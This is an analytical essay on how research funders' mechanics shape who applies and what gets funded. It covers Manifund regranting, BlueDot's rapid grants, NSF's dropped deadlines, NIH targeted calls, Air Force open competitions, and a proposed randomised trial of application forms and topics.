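When proposals are public, one funder can act on what another has found. In 2024 the researcher Gavin Leech asked on Manifund for $8,000 to $17,600 to update a survey of AI safety research, and Nanda covered the minimum. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy saw the project in Chen's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*. Open Philanthropy then decided to recommend another $5,000, although Leech had not applied for its funding.

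Putz pointed out that the project would have been eligible for one of Open Philanthropy's calls. Chen had known about the call but hadn't thought Leech should apply. Chen had the impression that Open Philanthropy mostly funded requests above $100,000, that its form would take three hours to two days, and that a decision would take three months.

Putz replied that the team made many grants below $100,000, that Leech could have finished the form in far less than two days, and that a decision would probably have taken much less than three months, especially if Leech had said it was urgent. But Putz accepted that the form was slightly long for such a small project, and that most people would need more time for it than for Leech's Manifund description. Neither of them had timed anyone filling in the form.

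The decision rule suggests that the length of the form was not the main obstacle. At $30 an hour, a three-hour application costs the applicant $90 and one that takes two eight-hour days costs $480. Leaving aside the wait, a $5,000 grant is worth applying for if the chance of success is above about 2% for the shorter application and 10% for the longer one. But someone who thinks the funder doesn't make small grants will put their chance near zero and won't fill in even a short form. Chen suggested that Open Philanthropy list examples of past grants with their sizes and say how long the form takes. The examples would probably have helped Leech more.

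Chen also admitted reading "3 months or less" as "about 3 months", a habit learned from how other organisations treat their published timelines. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had taken about five months that year to decide on a $90,000 grant to Manifund, up from two or three in earlier years. A funder that usually answers early may therefore still lose applicants who expect delays because of their experience with other funders.

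### Small sums and narrow support

BlueDot started its rapid grants to help people on its own courses. The grants reimbursed costs such as computing and typically didn't pay for people's time. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging about $650. A request for a few hundred dollars of computing from someone already on a course needs little investigation.

BlueDot then raised the maximum to $10,000, with a possible phone call for requests above $5,000. The maximum is now $20,000, and the grants can cover living costs. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants, nearly all of them that year. Later that month the total reached 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200. The newest 181 grants were larger, averaging about $4,400.

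BlueDot doesn't say who makes these decisions. Manifund found two "Talent Investors" on BlueDot's staff list and nobody with "grants" in their title. After approval, the applicant submits a claim and BlueDot completes any required checks before paying a lump sum, so applicants wait longer for the money than for the decision. Recipients have to send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

BlueDot's larger grants take longer:

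| BlueDot programme | Average grant | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | $3,200 | 5 days on average |
| Career Transition Grants | about $60,000 | 12 days on average |
| Media Grants | $73,000 | about 4 weeks |
| Seed Grants for new projects and organisations | $79,000 | about 4 weeks |

BlueDot decides on career grants in less than half the time it takes to decide on seed grants, but career grants are about three-quarters the size, so size can't be the only reason for the difference in speed. One person's plan to change jobs is probably easier to assess than a plan for a new organisation.

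Checking a small grant thoroughly is also poor value. If staff time costs $75 an hour, ten hours of investigation adds $750, or 23%, to the cost of a $3,200 grant, but less than 1% to the cost of a $100,000 grant. The investigation is worthwhile only if it improves the average grant by about the same percentage. This argument supports BlueDot's quick decisions better than AISTOF's, unless Zhang already knows most recipients well.

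A funder can also narrow what it pays for. On 24 August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further. The offer covers research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests questions such as whether safeguards survive further training and whether training can improve a model's defensive hacking skills more than its offensive ones.

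Credits should need less financial checking than cash because the recipient can't spend them on anything else. The professor in the earlier example might value $50,000 in credits almost as much as cash if her project needs them, but the independent researcher would still need money to live on. Funders also still need to check the research itself, because some of the suggested work involves trying to remove a model's safeguards to see how dangerous it could become.

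### What can go wrong when one person decides

Manifund wants regrantors to use their personal networks to find projects that larger funders miss. Evan Hubinger, for example, had mentored Jesse Hoogland before helping to fund the research that became Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. Richardson argues in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that donors may know Hubinger does good work, but they can benefit from what he knows about other people only through regranting. A stranger with an equally good idea would have had no such mentor to vouch for it.

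A regrantor may also rely on other people's opinions. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had influenced his assessment "extremely heavily". If those colleagues belong to the same circle, they may all overlook people outside it.

Manifund tries to counter this by choosing regrantors from different places, subjects and employers, and by letting anyone post a proposal. But many of the 2025 regrantors had first received regrants themselves, and some also have roles at other funders, so an applicant who fails to persuade one of them may meet the same person at the next funder. Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch were also the initial reviewers for a $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, which funded 33 of 581 applications. Zhang advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme and makes speculation grants for SFF, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan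 Zhang*.

Conflicts of interest are common in such a small field. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure while employed at the AI Futures Project, which was working with Lightcone on new projects. Three regrantors each gave $5,000 to the AI Futures Project, where their fellow regrantor Thomas Larsen worked. Chen approved a proposal from AI Digest, which makes AI demonstrations, and gave it $10,000 as a regrantor.

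All of this is public, and Mangla disclosed the connection when making the grant. Manifund argues that it gives more detail about its regrants than any other AI safety funder gives about its grants. That detail makes conflicts easier to spot, but if the money goes out within a week, people have only a few days to object.

The most serious worry is that one person's mistake is enough to fund a harmful project. Suppose a project looks useful but would do damage, and each of 13 regrantors has a 5% chance of missing the problem. If all 13 evaluate it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%. A three-person panel that required two votes would fund it less than 1% of the time.

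The same arithmetic helps good projects that most people don't understand. If each regrantor has a 20% chance of seeing the merit of an unusual idea, the idea has a 95% chance of finding at least one supporter, compared with a 10% chance of winning two votes on the panel. In practice, regrantors don't all look at every proposal, and they can read each other's comments, so someone who spots a danger can warn the others if they comment before the money goes out.

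Small grants limit how much money a funder can waste, but not how much harm a project can do. Dan Hendrycks made a $190,000 regrant for a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, including biological, chemical and cyber threats. The set became a standard test of whether researchers can remove such knowledge from a model. But someone has to judge which of these questions are safe to publish, and a regrantor from another field might not see the risk.

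A quick payment is also hard to undo. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth, saying it had learned of public statements it found objectionable. Wentworth had already received a speculation grant.

AI may offer a second opinion without much delay. Max Harms, who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, read more than 100 applications alone and noted how promising each one seemed. According to *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, separate AI agents then assessed each application independently. Eight applicants received a total of $132,000. An AI review can catch things a tired reader misses, but an agent that sees only the application can't tell whether the applicant is reliable.

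### What the grants achieved

Manifund has published far more about results than the other programmes, but it chose which examples to include. *Regranting in 2026* presents six successes, which together received about $740,000, roughly a seventh of all the money Manifund's regrantors have given.

The first is Timaeus, which received $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. It later won $500,000 from SFF and merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget to date. But this calculation treats later fundraising as a measure of the good a project does, and credits the first funder with growth that might have happened anyway. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks Timaeus would probably have raised the later money regardless. Hoogland says the regrant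 let the team start months earlier, which is a better measure of what the quick decision achieved.

Speed seems to have mattered more for Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. In October 2023, when Long was unsure whether to ask for support, Becker gave him $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A two-month review would have taken longer than the research. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. By contrast, Apollo Research had already raised $2 million from other funders when regrantors gave it $335,000, so Manifund itself finds that grant less exciting.

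Leech's survey came out in December 2024. It was about as thorough as the previous edition but received roughly half as many upvotes on LessWrong. Leech never produced the polished version for policymakers that the larger budget was meant to cover, and put the leftover money towards the next edition. Richardson would still have backed the project knowing this, but Nanda, who had paid for the minimum version, was less sure.

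Manifund's proposals are public whether or not anyone funds them, so a researcher could run a fairer test by taking every proposal from one year and comparing the outcomes of the funded and unfunded projects. This comparison would include projects that failed, although regrantors may pick projects that would have done well anyway.

BlueDot could do something similar with the reports it requires from grantees, but it does not seem to have published any overall results. AISTOF and OpenAI do not seem to have published outcome data for their grants either.

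## Whether mechanics matter as much as the choice of topic

Proposals to NSF's earth science programmes fell by more than half when the programmes dropped their deadlines, while applications to the Long-Term Future Fund roughly quadrupled after it did the same. Dropping deadlines can't explain both results on its own, so some other difference between the funders must have mattered.

### Why the same change had opposite results

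Most of NSF's applicants lost little by waiting for a deadline. They have salaries, and many are well established. About 40% of the researchers who apply to the biology directorate finished their degrees 11 to 20 years ago (Charalambakis 2024, *NSF BIO Shares Updates on 'No Deadline' Policy Metrics*). The professor in the earlier example expects to gain $8,000 from a grant before costs and loses at most $1,200 by waiting six months for a deadline. That loss would rarely stop her from applying, so NSF gains very little from people like her by removing the deadline, and its removal makes the proposal easier to put off.

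The independent researcher has much more to gain from rolling applications. Suppose his idea comes on a random day and the fund takes two months to decide. Those two months start at the next closing date if the fund holds three rounds a year, and on the day he applies if it takes rolling applications. He expects to gain $10,000 and loses $4,000 for every month after his savings run out.

| His savings when the idea comes | Applies with three rounds a year | Applies with rolling applications | Increase |
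|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% of the time | Always | 8 times |
| One month | 37% of the time | Always | 2.7 times |
| Two months | 62% of the time | Always | 1.6 times |

Shorter waits could therefore have produced a quadrupling only if the typical applicant had about two weeks of savings. Many of the fund's applicants probably had more, and those with jobs or university places would have behaved more like the professor.

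The short form may explain why the fund's applicant numbers didn't fall as NSF's did, since people have less reason to put off a form that takes under an hour. But people could presumably fill in a short form during the rounds too, so this doesn't explain the growth. Most applications still arrived on the last day of a round, so the fund probably lost some applicants when it dropped its deadlines, and other changes more than made up for the loss.

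One of those changes was that the fund had more money. At the funding rate and average grant size of 2020, the $9.1 million it gave in the year from March 2022 would have been enough for about 1,480 applications, but it received only 878. If people apply until their chances fall back to the usual level, the extra money was more than enough to attract all the new applicants. More applications may also have brought in more money, because a fund with more good projects can ask donors for more.

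AI safety was also growing, while earth science was a settled field. The fund's first published count after the change begins about a year later, so it includes a year or more of that growth, whereas NSF started counting immediately. Over the next 11 months the fund received applications at a rate of 900 a year, hardly more than before. We would expect a one-off jump followed by a plateau if the new rules had caused the increase. But by then the fund was short of money and rejecting more people, which may have discouraged others from applying.

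A five-week government shutdown in fiscal year 2019 also complicates NSF's figures. Fesler and Fox point out that it stopped NSF's review panels and might have reduced proposals, just after engineering and biology had dropped their deadlines. The shutdown can't explain the 2015 fall in proposals, and it matters less for the Arctic and Antarctic programmes because Fesler and Fox compared them with programmes that went through the same shutdown.

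Nobody has made a similar comparison for the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would be a natural fund to compare it with, since it kept its rounds while the field grew. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's applications also quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund's dropping its rounds probably had little effect. Until someone checks, NSF's experience is better evidence than the Long-Term Future Fund's of what a deadline does.

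It is less clear how long the effect on NSF lasts. Better odds should bring some applicants back, and the gap in proposals narrowed after the first year in the Antarctic programme, but it widened in the Arctic programme. Accounts of success rates also differ. The rate in biology doubled between 2011 and 2020 according to the University of Houston article, but Charalambakis reports that it stayed at about 20% after the deadlines ended.

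Removing deadlines may also have changed what people proposed. Fesler and Fox estimate that the average polar project asked for $265,000 to $294,000 more than it would have with deadlines. Researchers may have used the extra time to plan bigger projects, or they may have stopped submitting the small proposals they used to put together for a deadline. Like their other estimates, these are exploratory.

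### What it costs to draw scientists to a new topic

The best evidence on targeted calls comes from NIH, which accepts proposals on almost any health-related subject but sometimes reserves money for particular topics through a request for applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change the direction of their research. The data run from 2002 to 2009, according to ACSH, a US science advocacy group that summarized an earlier version of the paper.

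Myers first needed to measure how far each call was from each scientist's past work. The measure compares the text of the call with the scientist's publications, using the formula

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two texts and the sum runs over all topics *j*. A topic's weight *w* in a text is higher if the text uses it often and if it is rare elsewhere. Two texts that both discuss an unusual virus therefore score higher than two that both discuss cells.

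Pairing scientists with calls gave 20.2 million combinations. The scientist applied in only 0.055% of them, about one in 1,800. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer.

Competition complicates this because a generous call attracts rivals, which makes it less appealing. Myers couldn't observe how many rivals each scientist expected, so the estimate came from predicting every scientist's chance of applying, based on their past work and the features of the call, and adding up these chances. The model also allows for some scientists being more likely to apply to any call.

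The paper's main result is that getting a scientist to move one standard deviation away from their usual work takes about a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that it takes an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small difference in topic. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same kind of monkey is about one standard deviation closer to that work than developing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, though most outsiders would call all three the same field.

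A call for a particular kind of research mainly attracts scientists who already do very similar work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

We can compare this with the cost of a long form for the professor in the earlier example. If a grant's value to her is proportional to its size, quadrupling it adds $24,000 to her expected gain of $8,000. Cutting the form from 100 hours to five saves her $9,500. On these numbers, one small step away from her usual topic costs her about two and a half times as much as the long form. Shortening the form won't be enough to make her take up an unfamiliar subject, but it can easily determine whether she applies for a grant on a subject she already studies.

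AI safety researchers may be cheaper to redirect than biomedical ones. One piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas a researcher who switches machine-learning problems can often keep the same computers and much of the same code. NIH also tends to issue these calls for neglected subjects, which scientists may dislike. If so, part of the fourfold increase compensates them for doing unpopular work rather than for changing direction. However, a mathematician or lawyer who takes up AI safety changes direction by much more than one standard deviation.

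### What happens after people move

Drawing people to a topic is useful only if they do good work there. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the impact of researchers' papers and patents falls steeply the further they move from their earlier work, an effect they call the "pivot penalty". Their data cover 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, and the penalty has grown over time, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

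The penalty is a warning for funders whose calls aim to attract newcomers, as Open Philanthropy's and AISI's did in 2025. But the data can't show what newcomers would have achieved in their old field, and some people move because their old subject no longer yields much. A first paper in a neglected field may also have few readers because few people work in that field.

Myers is more optimistic about targeted calls. The 2018 version concluded that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. By 2020, Myers thought that more productive scientists were applying to the targeted calls, and that this might more than offset the extra cost. The appendix gives only weak support for that view. Winning either kind of grant led scientists to publish in somewhat more prestigious journals, but none of the versions found a statistically significant difference between the two at the 5%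 level.

ACSH adds that many winners returned to their earlier interests when the funding ended. A funder that wants researchers to stay on a topic may therefore need to offer several grants in a row or reach researchers before they settle on a subject. NIH's targeted calls did not reach such researchers especially well. In Myers's sample, new investigators submitted 20% of the applications to those calls, compared with 26% of other applications.

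### Who knows where the gaps are

The argument for naming topics is that nobody would otherwise propose some important work. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls in areas where the agency had no active grants. Thomas Insel, then head of the National Institute of Mental Health, gave similar reasons, including wanting to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". He also thought that a separate call protected risky ideas, which could suffer when they competed with ordinary proposals.

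However, naming a gap doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill it, as Open Philanthropy found with its governance call. Myers's results suggest a reason, since few people would have been working close enough to a subject like the verification of international agreements for a call to attract them.

The case for an open call is that applicants know about opportunities the funder has never heard of. The US Air Force has tested this on a large scale. It funded small companies through narrow competitions, such as one for a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

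*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Both used the same selection process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal and a cutoff in the ranking decided who won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that had never won an award before.

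| Effect of winning on the chance of | Open competition | Named topic |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | Increase |

The open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, but this doesn't explain the whole result. Firms that had earlier applied to the narrow competitions also benefited from winning an open one. Among the narrow competitions, those with vaguer topics led to more patents. Howell and colleagues think firms were adapting technology they already had for a buyer that hadn't known about it.

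This is strong evidence that the choice of topic can matter even when the mechanics stay the same. But most AI safety calls are far broader than a search for aircraft paint, so naming their subjects does less harm. The Air Force is also a huge customer, and its approval helps a firm attract investors. A researcher who finds a better way to test a model for deception may have nobody to sell it to. Patents and venture capital would also be poor measures of success for that work.

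An easy form helps an open call because people with half-formed ideas are more likely to spend an hour than a month finding out whether a funder likes them. That is the argument for the small grants that BlueDot and the Long-Term Future Fund made to people without a track record. It is harder to test than the argument for naming topics, because a funder can check whether anyone filled the gaps it listed, but it can't list the ideas it hasn't thought of.

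Other features of a grant seem to have little influence on what researchers do with it. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked US professors how receiving a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Making the grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the share choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design matters more for who applies than for how winners work. They didn't vary the application form or the wait for a decision, and the professors were predicting their own behaviour.

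NIH is moving away from narrow calls. Penn Medicine's *NIH Policy Changes* warns researchers that the agency will publish far fewer of them and will instead list "Highlighted Topics", which applicants can address through its general calls. NIH's *From Scientific Learners to Leaders* (2026) describes three new broad calls for research education as part of the same simplification.

NIH's list of highlighted topics could be used to measure the effect of naming a topic, because the form and timetable are the same for every subject. If applications on a topic rise after NIH highlights it, and applications on similar topics don't, the highlighting probably caused the increase. But NIH tends to highlight subjects that are already attracting attention, so the comparison topics would need to have had similar application trends beforehand.

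### Two targeted calls from autumn 2026

Two AI-related calls that closed in October show how differently funders can treat applicants after naming their topics. The Astralis Foundation ran its call on "middle powers", such as the UK, Japan and the EU, with Macroscopic Ventures, another philanthropic funder. It suggested projects ranging from helping governments understand the stakes to helping the US and China coordinate. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered places at research hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

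| | Astralis and Macroscopic | Foresight Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Middle powers and AI | Locally owned computing, coordination and accountability, and AI-led biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology |
| Typical grant | $100,000–$2M | $30,000–$100,000, with computing and office space available |
| First form | Under an hour with a project in mind | – |
| Deadline | 23 October | 31 October |
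| First reply | Within 4 weeks | – |
| Final decision | Within 8 weeks | About 3 months after the deadline |

A dash means the funder gives no figure. Astralis advised people to apply early, but applying early to Foresight doesn't bring a faster decision, because the three months start at the deadline. Two months of savings would last the independent researcher just about until Astralis decided. With Foresight, he would lose about $4,000 even if he applied on the last day, and more if he applied earlier.

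Foresight also gave strong priority to people who would work at the hubs in person and considered requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. For someone in Nairobi, this preference probably matters more than the topic, the application form and the wait for a decision combined. People who can move benefit from it, because the hubs give them colleagues as well as a workspace.

Applicants to Foresight, which limited its call to named topics, could let it share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which accepts almost anything. One form could therefore enter a project in both calls. This makes applying to a narrow call less risky, since a good project outside Foresight's priorities might still find a funder.

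We could learn little about the effects of topic or mechanics by comparing the number of applications to these two calls, because the calls also differ in money, location and the kinds of people they were meant to attract. To separate the effects, someone would have to vary one thing at a time.

### A trial that could separate the effects

Fesler and Fox considered asking NSF to drop deadlines in randomly chosen programmes. This would remove most doubts about cause and effect, but it would take several years, might need many programmes, and would stop programme staff from deciding for themselves. An AI safety funder could get an answer sooner by randomising people instead of programmes.

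It could draw up a list of comparable researchers and invite each of them, at random, to one of four calls.

| | One-hour form | Ten-hour form |
|---|---|---|
| Named topic | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Any AI safety topic | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The size of the grants, the deadline and the turnaround time would be the same for everyone. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

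where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who apply in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the funder needs about 680 people in each group, or 2,720 in all.

Because half the people get each form and half get each kind of topic, the same sample can test the effects of both form and topic. Comparing everyone who got the short form with everyone who got the long one puts 1,360 people in each group, enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 13.5%. To detect a five-point difference between the short form's effect on an open call and its effect on a targeted one, the funder would need about twice as many people.

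The assumption that 10% would apply is the weakest part of this plan. If only 2% applied with the long form and 3% with the short one, each group would need about 3,800 people to detect the difference. At the rate in Myers's data, detecting a 50% increase would take about 143,000 people per group, more than all the scientists who could have applied to an NIH call. A personal invitation should draw a much higher response than a public notice, but the funder should test this with a few hundred invitations first. People who have taken an AI safety course or published a related paper would be more likely to respond than machine-learning researchers in general.

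If the short form attracts more people and each group has the same budget, its applicants will also have a lower chance of funding. To avoid this, the funder could promise to fund 20% of applications in every group. If 15% of people fill in the short form and 10% fill in the long one, the funder would receive 340 applications and make 68 grants. At $50,000 each, the grants would cost $3.4 million, about a third of what Astralis set out to give.

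Counting applications would show which call attracts more people, but not whether their projects are better. Reviewers can't fairly compare a one-hour form with a ten-hour one, because the longer form contains more information. The funder could ask all applicants for the same 300-word summary and have outside reviewers score only that. It could also use Myers's similarity measure to see whether the named topic drew people away from their earlier work, and check after two years what the funded projects had produced.

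Researchers in the same laboratory would soon notice that they had received different forms. Some would share the easier one, and others might resent the harder one and not apply. The funder could avoid this by sending the same call to everyone in a laboratory, but it would then need more people, because colleagues tend to behave alike.

Invitations also can't reach people the funder doesn't know about, who are the people an open call is meant to find. To include them, the funder could advertise a single public page and show each visitor one of the four calls at random. It could then count how many visitors in each group started the form and how many finished. The count would leave out people who never visited the page, but it would include some who were on no invitation list.
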